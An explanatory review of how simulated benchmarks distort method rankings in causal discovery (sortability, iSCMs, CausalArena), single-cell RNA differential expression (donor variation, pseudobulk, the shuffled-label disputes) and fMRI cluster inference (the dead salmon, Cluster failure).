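Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, moved the standardising step inside the simulation. In their *internally standardised* models (iSCMs), the program computes a variable from its parents, rescales it to mean 0 and variance 1, and only then passes it on to its effects:

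$$X_j = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{parents}(j)} w_{kj}\tilde{X}_k + N_j, \qquad \tilde{X}_j = \frac{X_j - \operatorname{E}[X_j]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X_j)}}.$$

In the example chain, B has variance 3.25 before rescaling, as it did in the ordinary simulation. But C now receives a version of B with variance 1, so its variance before rescaling is also 3.25 instead of 8.31. The correlations between A and B and between B and C are both 0.83. $R^2$ is 0.69 for A and C and 0.82 for B, so $R^2$-sortability is exactly 0.5.

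Noise can no longer vanish either. If no variable has more than $m$ parents, no weight exceeds $w$ in absolute value, and every noise term has variance $\sigma^2$, the causes explain at most

$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{m^2w^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of any variable's variance. For the chain this limit is 0.69, however long the chain becomes.

Ormaniec and colleagues also proved two theorems about *forests*, graphs that have no loops even when you ignore the arrows' direction. Both theorems concern linear models with equal noise variances.

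The first theorem is about ordinary simulations that researchers standardise afterwards. If all the weights are known to be above 1 in absolute value, the correlations in a chain must rise in the direction of the arrows. A correlation of 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C therefore rules out C → B → A. The graph A ← B → C remains possible, with weights of 1.5 and about 2.7, unless the simulator is also known never to use weights above 2. For forests in general, knowing that the weights are above 1 settles the direction of all but at most one edge in each connected group of edges that the Markov equivalence class leaves undirected. The usual weights go down to 0.5, so the theorem does not cover the standard benchmarks exactly, but it does prove that the choice of weights alone can make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable.

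The second theorem shows that this loophole doesn't exist in iSCMs with Gaussian noise. Every graph in the equivalence class can produce the same data, with the same noise variances and the same weights on the corresponding arrows. For example, with both weights at 1.5, A → B → C, its reverse and A ← B → C are indistinguishable, so knowing how the simulator picks its weights doesn't help to tell them apart.

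This guarantee holds only for forests, and Ormaniec and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables. A forest has fewer arrows than variables, but the popular test graphs average two arrows per variable, so the evidence for iSCMs on those graphs is experimental. In the main experiments, R²-sortability stayed close to 0.5.

R²-SortnRegress did worse on iSCMs than on standardised data, as expected. So did AVICI, a neural network pretrained on standardised simulations, which suggests that it had learned to use the correlation pattern. PC and greedy equivalence search did better on iSCMs in large systems, plausibly because near-deterministic relationships had hindered them on standardised data. Standardising after the simulation can therefore distort a ranking by helping some methods and hurting others.

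NOTEARS did best on raw data, and it did better on iSCMs than on standardised data even though varsortability is ½ in both. To find out why, Ormaniec and colleagues built models that kept the variances of raw data, with an average varsortability of 0.99, but took their noise variances from either iSCMs or standardised SCMs. NOTEARS still did better with the noise variances from iSCMs, which are much closer to equal. This supports Ng and colleagues' argument that standardising hurts NOTEARS partly by making the noise variances unequal.

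### A simulator without units

Both repairs remove a known artifact. In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) instead ask which patterns a real dataset should have.

They argue that we should not generally expect variance to rise along a causal graph, because a variable's number of ancestors depends on where the modeller chose to start. In a chain X → Y → Z with weights and noise variances of 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. A scientist who never measured X would draw Y → Z, making Y a root, but its variance would still be 2. A simulator that gives every root a variance of 1 and every later variable more builds the scientist's choice of starting point into the data.

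The argument is about what to assume when nobody knows anything specific about a system, so particular systems can still be strongly sortable. Herman and colleagues cite Lohse and Wahl, who measured two real time series, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device, and found them at opposite extremes of both kinds of sortability.

Their own simulator has to meet three conditions. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. The strength of a variable's mechanism may depend on how many parents it has, but not on the rest of the graph. The ratio between a parent's contribution and the noise can take any positive value.

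With a single parent, the recipe is short. The program draws a number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1, chooses a sign at random, and sets

$$X_j = \pm r X_k + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,N_j,$$

where $N_j$ has variance 1. The correlation between cause and effect is then equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. With several parents, the program draws the weights as a random point inside a ball, so that their squares add up to $r^2$, gives the noise the remaining variance, and rescales everything to correct for correlations among the parents.

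An iSCM with the usual weights produces a much narrower range of correlations. When a variable has only one parent, the correlation between the two always lies between 0.45 and 0.89 in absolute value, so the data never contain a very weak or nearly perfect relationship between such a pair. A wider range of weights would relax this limit, but the benchmarks did not use one.

Herman and colleagues think R²-sortability should usually be slightly below 0.5. A common cause affects all its effects, and because each effect has independent noise, a regression on enough of them can predict the cause almost perfectly. A common effect has its own noise, independent of its causes, which limits how well they can predict it. Causes therefore tend to have slightly higher R² than effects. The simulator from Herman and colleagues shows this mild reverse pattern, and so do iSCMs, where it grows stronger as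 graphs become denser. Two other proposed repairs overcorrected. One pushed R²-sortability as far below 0.5 as it had originally been above it, and the other reversed varsortability.

Herman and colleagues then ran several algorithms on data from the standard simulator, the four earlier repairs and their own. On standard data, NOTEARS scored highest, closely followed by BOSS, which searches over orderings of the variables. Every repair reduced both scores, and NOTEARS fell by far the most. BOSS led on the data without varsortability, but it scored much lower on data from the new simulator than on the other repairs, including iSCMs. The new simulator and iSCMs have similar sortability, so the extra drop must have another cause, perhaps the wider range of effect strengths. A simulator can therefore favour particular methods even when both kinds of sortability are near 0.5.

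A simulator designed from principles can still produce data with a pattern its designers did not plan. When Herman and colleagues extended theirs to time series, they were surprised to find that the data were slightly R²-sortable.

### The Sachs protein data

The best-known real dataset for testing causal discovery methods contains measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human cells, published by Karen Sachs and others in 2005. The part without interventions has 853 observations, and biologists' consensus graph has 17 arrows. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57 on this protein dataset. They found that most algorithms did about as well as regressions in a random order or a graph with no arrows. Standardising the data made a small and inconsistent difference, unlike in the simulations.

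The 2023 team repeated the exercise with 30 resampled versions of the data. The table gives their average errors, where lower is better.

| Method | Structural intervention distance | Structural Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 43.7 | 11.4 |
| Sorting by variance | 45.1 | 15.5 |
| R²-SortnRegress | 48.1 | 14.4 |
| Fast greedy equivalence search | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| Random order | 52.6 | 16.2 |
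| No arrows | 53 | 17 |

PC did best, with about a third fewer wrong connections than the empty graph. But as in the simulations, the researchers gave it the correct direction wherever it had left one open. On the intervention distance, which mainly tests the causal order, no method made even a fifth fewer errors than the empty graph.

R²-sortability was 0.82 on the full dataset, similar to its value in many simulations, but sorting by R² was only modestly better than a random order. One dataset cannot show whether such values are typical of real systems, and *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* treats that as an open question.

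The two studies report different varsortability, 0.57 in the first and 0.65 in the second, for data with the same numbers of observations, variables and arrows. Chance in the resampling is unlikely to explain the difference, because the first study's values had a standard deviation of only 0.01. The method of counting paths is unlikely to explain it either, since the second study used the first one's code. That leaves differences in the inputs. Varsortability depends on units, so taking logarithms of the measurements, for example, could change it. Sortability on real data is also only as reliable as the graph used to calculate it, and the two consensus graphs may have had the same number of arrows in slightly different places. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

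### CausalArena's simulated systems

If one simulator can favour one method, an obvious response is to use many. CausalArena, the 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, contains 1,200 simulated systems and compares 18 methods. A thousand are purely synthetic, with 10 families of graphs, 16 of mechanisms and 15 of noise. Another hundred imitate everyday operations such as health care or water supply, and the last hundred include formulas from science and engineering.

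One of the everyday systems describes a day of wildfire smoke, with 20 variables and 26 arrows. Smoke near a house raises the reading of an official monitor, a high reading can trigger an alert, and the alert makes people spend less time outdoors. In one of the scientific systems, a weather station's air pressure, height and temperature determine the pressure at sea level through the standard formula.

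The table gives the average F1 of selected methods on data without interventions.

| Method | Synthetic | Everyday operations | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES (greedy search) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| CauScale (pretrained) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
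| AVICI (pretrained) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

FoundCause led in all three families, but the ranking below it changed. CauScale scored well above AVICI on the synthetic systems but well below it on the scientific ones, where it barely beat a random order. NOTEARS, which had looked strong in 2018, matched the random order on the synthetic systems and scored below it on the other two families.

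Pretrained methods learn from huge numbers of simulated systems, so a high score may partly reflect how closely the test resembles the training simulators. Public benchmarks can also end up in later training data, so Li and colleagues have released only half of their benchmark's systems and plan to publish the rest in stages.

They also tried to measure the overlap. They used papers and code to work out which kinds of graph, mechanism, noise and starting variable each pretrained method had trained on, then compared its lead over four search methods on familiar and unfamiliar kinds. FoundCause led by about 60% on both. TabCausal led by 22% on unfamiliar kinds, about four percentage points less than on familiar ones. AVICI lost the most, about six points, and FoundCause and TabCausal stayed first and second.

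This is only partly reassuring, because the check depends on what developers chose to document and covers one property at a time. A test system with an unfamiliar kind of noise may still have a familiar graph and mechanisms.

### Where the real graphs come from

FoundCause kept its lead on unfamiliar categories and on two families of more lifelike systems, but lost it to CDFM on the benchmark's thirteen real tables. Neither of the first two checks predicted this loss. The lifelike systems may be a weaker test than they appear, because algorithms receive only columns of numbers, without the realistic names, and people and language models still wrote the graphs and many of the mechanisms.

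The published graphs used to score methods on real data could also be at fault, since nobody has verified them. If an algorithm proposes an arrow that the experts left out, the score counts it as an error even if the arrow is real. The sample is also small and uneven. Four of the thirteen tables come from a single application, PetShop, and each method's scores varied widely from table to table. So the real tables are good evidence that synthetic rankings may not transfer, but much weaker evidence that CDFM is the best method for real data.

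Physical testbeds provide more reliable ground truth. The Causal Chambers are two laboratory devices, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, in which researchers control the causal relationships. Like the phantoms used in medical imaging, they have real physics and sensors but are far simpler than the systems scientists usually want to understand. The thirteen tables include data from both devices, but these two tables provide little evidence about how methods would perform on data about genes or economies.

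Interventions provide another source of evidence, because if researchers change one variable and a second responds, the first is a cause of the second, even if experts believed otherwise. CausalBench applies this to gene networks, using data from cells in which researchers have perturbed genes. However, a response doesn't show whether the effect is direct or passes through other genes, so even a perfect set of single-gene experiments may not determine every arrow in the network. On the seven real tables with interventions, four algorithms improved when given the interventional data, two hardly changed, and one got worse.

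One compromise is to fit a model to real data and then treat the fitted model as the truth. CausalTime does this for time series. It trains a neural network to predict the series, takes a causal graph from the network or from expert knowledge, and generates new data that obey the graph. The new data resemble the original and have a known causal graph. But as Herman and colleagues observe, the first step is ordinary prediction, which doesn't separate causes from correlates. Such data may therefore leave out the kind of system on which prediction-based methods fail.

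### The case for better synthetic experiments

Poinsot and colleagues argued in their 2025 position paper that causal machine learning needs more rigorous synthetic experiments, and that real data cannot replace them. The strongest support for this view is that a simulation can reveal why a method fails, because researchers can vary the system that generates the data. With a real dataset, they get one score and cannot vary the system behind it.

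In one CausalArena experiment, Li and colleagues kept the same hundred systems of 30 variables and changed only the type of intervention. IGSP, a method that tests which relationships stay the same under intervention, scored 0.40 with the default interventions but 0.13 when each intervention changed several variables at once, probably because its tests need enough samples for each intervention. A biologist who plans to perturb several genes at a time can use that result even without trusting the exact numbers.

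Another experiment varied only the number of observations. FoundCause improved from 0.43 with 100 observations to 0.64 with 1,000, but reached only 0.66 with 10,000. CauScale dropped from about 0.41 to 0.35 at the largest size, so more data do not always help a pretrained method. LiNGAM did relatively well on linear mechanisms, as its theory predicts, which is some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should.

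These comparisons hold only within the simulated systems, a limit that any defence of synthetic experiments has to accept, but researchers can at least make the simulator's assumptions visible. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* recommends that benchmarks report R²-sortability, separate the results by its level, and include the score of R²-SortnRegress. If a method barely beats this baseline on highly sortable data, the result is not enough evidence that the method can do more than sort. Herman and colleagues also want researchers to justify how they draw every weight and noise term, because removing artifacts one at a time only deals with those already found.

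## Single-cell RNA simulators that miss properties of real data

Researchers who study RNA in single cells usually fit their simulators to a real dataset first, whereas simulators in causal discovery mostly use made-up weights and noise. Even with this fitting, clustering methods have scored higher on simulated data than on real data, and their ranking has been different. Tests on real data also showed that popular methods for finding genes that differ between two conditions can report hundreds of differences where none exist.

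### Counting RNA in single cells

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* captures and counts some of these copies from each cell, producing a table with one row per gene and one column per cell. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (Giledereli, Temiz and Sattarzadeh Khanehbargh, 2026) uses a table of 25,834 genes in almost 1.3 million blood cells from 981 donors.

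Most entries in a table of single-cell RNA counts are zero, either because the gene is inactive in that cell or because the procedure misses RNA that is there. The counts are also much noisier than those from *bulk* sequencing, which pools the RNA of many cells, because a single cell contains so little RNA (Lähnemann, Köster and colleagues, *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science*, 2020).

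Three common tasks are *clustering*, which sorts cells into types; *batch correction* (or integration), which removes differences between separately processed groups of cells; and *differential expression* analysis, which looks for genes whose activity differs between conditions such as health and disease. The correct answers are hard to get for all three. Nobody has a complete list of the genes that respond to a disease, and the cell-type labels in a published dataset often come from a computer program. *Crafted experiments to evaluate feature selection methods for single-cell RNA-seq data* warns that testing methods against such labels can be circular.

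### How Splatter makes a table of counts

Splatter is the most popular simulator. Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues (2023) found it in 13 of the benchmark studies they surveyed for *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data*, and no other simulator in more than three. Zappia, Phipson and Oshlack (2017) describe its main model, Splat, in *Splatter*.

1. For each gene $i$, the program draws an average activity $\lambda_i$ from a gamma distribution. It gives a few randomly chosen genes a much higher value.
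2. For each cell $j$, it draws a total count $L_j$ from a log-normal distribution and divides this total among the genes, so that the expected count is $m_{ij} = L_j\lambda_i / \sum_k \lambda_k$.
3. It varies each expected count at random, using a gamma distribution with mean $m_{ij}$ and a relative spread $B$ that is larger for less active genes.
4. It draws the final count from a Poisson distribution with the varied mean.
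5. If the user wishes, it replaces some counts with zeros, more often for less active genes.

Steps 3 and 4 together produce a count that has variance $m + B^2m^2$ and is zero with probability $(1 + B^2m)^{-1/B^2}$. With $m = 0.1$ and $B^2 = 0.1$, this probability is about 0.90, so the table can be mostly zeros even without step 5.

Splatter estimates these distributions from a reference dataset, but treats the reference as a single uniform population. Users who want several cell types choose how many genes differ between the types and by how much. These choices provide the ground truth, but they also make the differences a method has to find the least realistic part of the data.

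Splat also draws each gene separately, so within one cell type, two genes are independent after accounting for the cell's total count. Real genes often rise and fall together, and this difference alone makes the data unsuitable for testing gene network inference. The basic model also has no donors, so all cells of one type vary as if they came from the same person. *splatPop* (Azodi, Zappia and colleagues, 2021) later extended Splatter to whole populations.

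SymSim (Zhang, Xu and Yosef, 2019, *Simulating multiple faceted variability in single cell RNA sequencing*) imitates both the biology and the laboratory work. Each gene switches on and off at random and produces RNA while it is on. The rates depend on a set of factors for each cell, each multiplied by the gene's sensitivity to it. Genes in the same cell share these factors, so their counts can be correlated. But the program draws the sensitivities at random, so the correlated genes are not the ones that work together in real cells. SymSim then simulates how the laboratory captures, copies and sequences the RNA, so a researcher can, for example, lower the capture rate and see which clustering methods perform worse.

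### Two comparisons of simulators

Crowell and colleagues checked how closely simulated tables resemble real ones. Cao, Yang and Yang (2021) did the same with a framework they called SimBench, in *A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*.

| | Cao and colleagues | Crowell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | 12 | 16 |
| Real datasets | 35 | 12 |
| Properties compared | 13 | 14 |
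| Real data used for comparison | Cells held back from the simulator | The cells used to fit the simulator |
| Most realistic simulators | ZINB-WaVE, SPARSim, SymSim | ZINB-WaVE, scDesign2, muscat |
| Tested effect on rankings of analysis methods | No | Yes |

Crowell and colleagues used five summaries of genes, such as the average and variance of a gene's activity and its correlation with other genes. Six more described cells, including the total count and the distance to other cells. The last three were *global* summaries of how strongly cell types or batches differ. For each one, they compared the real and simulated values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

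$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{sim}}(x)|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of values no greater than $x$. If 30% of real cells and 50% of simulated cells have a total count below 1,000, for example, then $D$ is at least 0.2. A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, gave similar results. Cao and colleagues compared smoothed versions of the distributions instead.

ZINB-WaVE did well in both studies. Cao and colleagues tested it against cells that were not used to fit it, so memorising the reference cannot explain its success. Two of Crowell and colleagues' top simulators, scDesign2 and muscat, were not in the earlier study, so the main disagreement is about SymSim, which was not among the best in their 2023 study. A larger study of 49 simulators, *Systematic evaluation with practical guidelines for single-cell and spatially resolved transcriptomics data simulation* (Duo, Li and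 colleagues, 2024), also found low realism in simulators with a kinetic model like SymSim's.

In SimBench, most simulators reproduced simple properties, such as the share of zeros per cell, but did worse on relationships between properties, such as how a gene's variance depends on its average. Crowell and colleagues instead found the largest errors in global summaries and correlations between cells. A simulator could imitate each cell type quite well and still get the differences between types wrong.

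Cao and colleagues also found that none of the 12 simulators they tested preserved the variation between patients. Four produced almost no genes that differed between cell groups, no matter how many the real data had.

A more realistic simulator can also provide less ground truth. ZINB-WaVE copies the cell types in its reference data and does not let the user choose which genes differ between them. Splatter was only average in Crowell and colleagues' comparison, but it lets the user choose those genes, which may be one reason so many benchmarks use it.

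### Clustering and batch correction on simulated data

Crowell and colleagues ran nine clustering methods on eight real datasets and on simulated versions of each to see whether the choice of data affects conclusions about methods. They matched each cluster to a known cell type and used F1 to score how well the two agreed.

F1 scores were consistently higher on simulated data than on real data, regardless of the simulator. The rankings of the nine methods on real and simulated data were only weakly correlated, and the rankings also differed between simulators. Some simulators gave almost identical scores for several reference datasets, which suggests that they had lost whatever made one dataset harder than another.

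Errors in the real labels may account for some of the gap in F1, because experts and programs sometimes assign a cell to the wrong type, while simulated labels are correct by construction. But label errors cannot explain why the simulators gave different results.

Results on simulated data carried over to real data better for batch correction. Crowell and colleagues tested six methods on eight datasets, using a score that combined how well they mixed cells from different batches and how much they distorted the arrangement of cells within each batch. The methods again scored too well on simulated data, but for most simulators the scores correlated well with those on real data. A researcher could therefore have used these simulations to choose a batch correction method, but not to predict how well it would work.

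The simulators that best imitated real data did not always rank methods most faithfully. Muscat was among the best at imitation, but its rankings of both clustering and batch correction methods were among the least faithful. SPsimSeq was only average at imitation but gave the most faithful ranking of batch correction methods.

### Cells from one donor are not independent

Differential expression shows how much damage a single missing property can do. Suppose a study measures one gene in three patients and three healthy people, with $n$ cells from each person. If the gene's activity varies between people with variance $\sigma_d^2$ and between cells of the same person with variance $\sigma_c^2$, the average of each group has variance

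$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{3n}.$$

More cells reduce only the second term. A test that treats all $3n$ cells as independent estimates the variance as roughly $(\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_c^2)/3n$, which is far too small.

With $\sigma_c^2 = 1$, $\sigma_d^2 = 0.1$ and 100 cells per person, the true variance is about ten times the estimate. A test with a nominal 5% false alarm rate would give a false alarm for about 54% of such genes, or about 84% with 1,000 cells per person. A simulator without variation between donors sets $\sigma_d^2$ to zero, so the same test would have its nominal 5% false alarm rate on the simulated data.

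The usual solution is *pseudobulk* analysis, which adds up the counts from all cells of one type in each sample and then compares the samples. In the example, this leaves three numbers per group instead of hundreds.

Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on real data in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*. They found 18 datasets for which the same laboratory had sequenced the same kind of purified cells under the same conditions, both singly and in bulk, and used the bulk results as the reference. One of the team later explained in *Hiding in plain sight* that a comparison based on simulations risked reproducing the simulator's assumptions.

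They tested 14 methods by how well each method's list of top genes agreed with the bulk list. All six pseudobulk methods agreed better with it than the methods that compared individual cells. The team had analysed most of the bulk data with the same six statistical procedures that the pseudobulk methods use, but this overlap doesn't explain the advantage, which disappeared when they applied those procedures to individual cells. It also disappeared when they added up random groups of cells instead of all the cells from one animal or person, so the advantage came from keeping the donors separate rather than from the software or the adding up.

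The team also created null data from real samples. In 14 datasets with at least six untreated samples, they randomly split the untreated samples into a false "treatment" group and a false "control" group. Methods that compared individual cells produced many more false positives than pseudobulk methods. In blood cells from one of these studies, ignoring which donor each cell came from led to hundreds of genes being falsely identified as differing between the groups. In a related dataset that recorded where in the spinal cord each measurement came from, the same error produced thousands of false positives per region.

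They then checked some predictions in tissue. After a spinal cord injury in mice, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test (the most widely used test) and a pseudobulk method selected largely different genes. They used fluorescent probes to measure 19 genes that only one of the methods had selected, and confirmed five of the six from the pseudobulk method but only three of the 13 from the rank-sum test. The sample is small and covers a single cell type, but the result agrees with the null data.

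A simulator can reveal the problem with treating cells as independent if it includes variation between donors. Simulation studies had already warned about this problem, and Squair and colleagues included donor variation in a simulation of their own. Comparisons of the remedies still depend on the details of the simulation. In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) corrected what they saw as flaws in an earlier simulation study by Zimmerman and others, and found that pseudobulk beat mixed models, which represent the variation between donors explicitly. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions from multi-subject single-cell RNA-seq data* also ranked pseudobulk above mixed models, but found that both approaches reduce false discoveries.

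Pseudobulk can miss real differences. *Cell DiffErential Expression by Pooling (CellDEEP) highlights issues in differential gene expression* argues that the case for pseudobulk rests largely on simulations and on benchmarks that treat its results as the truth. This objection does little to weaken the evidence from the bulk measurements, the divided control samples or the 2021 tissue experiment. The paper also finds that no method is best in every case, which is consistent with that evidence because a method with fewer false positives may also find fewer true positives.

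### Shuffled labels and a faulty semi-synthetic test

A similar dispute arose over bulk data from large groups of people. DESeq2 and edgeR, two standard programs for differential expression, assume that counts follow a negative binomial distribution, the gamma–Poisson mixture that Splatter also uses. In *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods when analyzing human population samples*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) tested both programs on 109 tumour samples, 51 taken before immunotherapy and 58 during it. They shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times to create null data.

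| | DESeq2 | edgeR |
|---|---|---|
| Genes reported with the real labels | 144 | 319 |
| Of these, genes also reported in at least half of the shuffled datasets | 22 (15%) | 194 (61%) |
| Chance of reporting more genes with shuffled labels than with real ones | 85% | 79% |

The false positives included many genes related to immunity, so a researcher could easily have mistaken them for an effect of the treatment. The programs also produced too many false positives on 12 other large datasets. Li and colleagues traced the problem to outliers, a few samples with counts far too high to fit the negative binomial distribution. They recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the values.

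This test did badly on single cells, where it treated cells from the same donor as independent, whereas each observation in these bulk data was a separate tissue sample. DESeq2 and edgeR did well in the pseudobulk comparison. Reliability therefore depends on the structure and size of the dataset as well as on the test.

To test whether the methods find real differences, Li and colleagues also made semi-synthetic data. They kept the original counts for some genes that clearly differed between two heart tissues and shuffled the counts for all the others. On these data, only the rank-sum test kept its *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported genes, at the target level.

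Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024) found in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* that the test itself had created false positives. Differential expression programs *normalise* the counts, roughly by dividing each count by its sample's total. Suppose the unaffected genes contribute 1,000 counts to every sample, while the affected genes contribute 1,000 in one tissue and 3,000 in the other. An unaffected gene with 10 counts in every sample makes up 0.5% of the total in the first tissue and 0.25% in the second, so after normalisation its expression appears to have halved.

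Li and colleagues had normalised the data for the other five methods but not for the rank-sum test. When Hejblum and colleagues ran all the methods on the same normalised data, the rank-sum test exceeded its nominal error rate too. When they normalised the data before shuffling it, the rank-sum test stayed within that rate, and so did dearseq, a rival method that some of them had developed.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) accepted in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* that the comparison had been unfair. They confirmed the problem in a new simulation, where normalising before the rank-sum test raised the false discovery rate from 3.5% to 7.9%, against a target of 5%. But they pointed out that the problem does not affect the first experiment, because shuffling every gene leaves no real differences to distort the totals. Hejblum and colleagues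 share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR, so that finding holds, but the claim that the rank-sum test is better than every alternative is much less secure.

Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, proposed keeping edgeR and DESeq2 but removing outliers by capping each gene's values at its 93rd percentile. On shuffled data, this reduced false positives by an average of 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2, though by only 41% for DESeq2 in one dataset. Ge and colleagues replied that capping did not solve the problem in simulated data that had no outliers and followed the negative binomial distribution exactly. Outliers may therefore not be the only cause, but the evidence for this comes from a simulator, scDesign3, rather than from real samples.

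### Which properties a simulator has to match

Newer generators learn from more data and imitate more kinds of measurement. *simPIC* (2026) simulates which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell. Spatial data, which record where in a tissue the RNA came from, now have their own simulators. *Multi-task benchmarking of spatially resolved gene expression simulation models* (2025) scores 13 of them on 35 measures, which cover both how closely the simulated data resemble real data and the results of spatial analyses.

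A more realistic simulator does not rule out an inverse crime. *Systematic benchmarking of computational methods to identify spatially variable genes* (2025) fits scDesign3 to real tissue and describes each gene's pattern with a Gaussian process, a standard model for smooth variation in space. Methods that rely on the same model could have an advantage on such data.

Developers still tend to judge a generator by how closely its output resembles real data overall. *Lingshu-Cell* (2026), which adapts the diffusion technique behind many image generators, beat two other generators on five measures of similarity, two of them correlations. Giledereli and colleagues showed how little a correlation can reveal by comparing three recent generators with a trivial baseline that draws each gene's count independently from a Poisson distribution.

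| Generator | Rank correlation with real data, gene by gene | Preservation of gene–gene correlations | Agreement with true cell types when real and synthetic cells are clustered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 0.998 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| scGFT | 0.984 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| scLDM | 0.995 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Cell2Sentence | 0.955 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The baseline scored highest in the first column and lowest in the last. Cell2Sentence, which the team had not trained on this dataset, preserved gene–gene correlations worst but beat the baseline in joint clustering. Another version of scGFT, which copied most genes directly from real cells, did better than the version in the table on all three measures. This shows that copying can raise a score for resemblance. But anyone could tell which cells this version had copied, which defeats the purpose of synthetic data meant to protect donors'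 privacy.

Crowell and colleagues call it an open question which summaries matter for which task. They found many of the gene summaries redundant, and suggest giving priority to global structure when testing clustering or batch correction. For differential expression, a simulator must at least include variation between donors to reveal false positives from treating cells as independent.

For other tasks, researchers could check across many simulators which kind of resemblance to real data predicts a faithful ranking of methods. This requires real datasets with trustworthy answers, which are scarce. Researchers could also change one property of a simulator at a time and see whether the ranking changes. This doesn't require real datasets with trustworthy answers, but it can test only the properties the simulator can represent.

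## Brain-scan statistics checked on real data with no effect

Squair and colleagues exposed false positives in gene studies by splitting untreated samples into two fake groups. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) applied the same idea to brain scans in *Cluster failure*, running about three million analyses on scans of people who had not done any task. The three most common software packages should have reported a false effect in 5% of analyses. With one common setting, the rate was mostly between 15% and 40%.

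### From a scan to an activation map

*Functional MRI* (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in brain activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called *voxels* and typically records a complete image every two or three seconds. To find the parts of the brain that respond to a task, software compares the signal $y_v(t)$ in each voxel $v$ with a predicted response $x(t)$, which rises after each period of the task and falls during rest:

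$$y_v(t) = \beta_v\, x(t) + \text{noise}.$$

The fitted number $\beta_v$ is large if the signal closely follows the task. In a group study, the software has one such number for each of $n$ people and divides their average by its standard error:

$$t_v = \frac{\bar\beta_v}{s_v/\sqrt{n}}.$$

An *activation map* colours the voxels where $t_v$ is above some threshold. Here $t_v$ comes from a *one-sample* test, which checks whether a group responds to the task at all. A *two-sample* test compares two groups, such as patients and healthy people.

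A map of 100,000 voxels involves 100,000 tests. If nobody's brain responds to the task and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about 5,000 voxels will appear active by chance. Early studies often used a stricter threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel, but *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that this still allows up to 100 false detections.

Researchers therefore try to control the *familywise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the brain. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. A voxel then needs p < 0.0000005 to count as significant. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* calls this far too conservative. Neighbouring voxels have similar values, so a scan contains many fewer than 100,000 independent tests, and such a strict threshold misses real effects.

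### The dead salmon

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. They analysed the scan with ordinary software, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum of three adjacent voxels, without correcting for the number of tests. They found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared when they applied a correction, even with the permitted error rate raised to 25%.

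Many researchers were skipping this correction. Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, in which 41% reported no formal correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

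The salmon study is often mentioned together with *Cluster failure*, but they concern different problems. Bennett and colleagues showed the danger of not correcting for multiple comparisons, whereas Eklund and colleagues found that a popular correction allowed more false positives than it was supposed to. Scanning one fish could not have revealed this, because measuring an error rate takes many analyses.

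### Cluster inference

The correction in question is *cluster inference*, which judges groups of neighbouring voxels by their size.

1. Choose a *cluster-defining threshold*, such as p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, and keep only the voxels that pass it.
2. Join neighbouring voxels that remain into clusters.
3. Work out how large a cluster chance would produce, and report only clusters of at least that size.

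The critical size $k$ should satisfy

$$P(\text{largest cluster in the brain} \geq k \mid \text{no effect}) = 0.05.$$

This lets researchers detect an effect that is too weak to stand out in any one voxel but extends over a large area. More voxels pass a threshold of p = 0.01 than one of p = 0.001, so chance produces larger clusters and $k$ has to be larger too. If the software calculates $k$ correctly, the false positive rate is 5% with either threshold.

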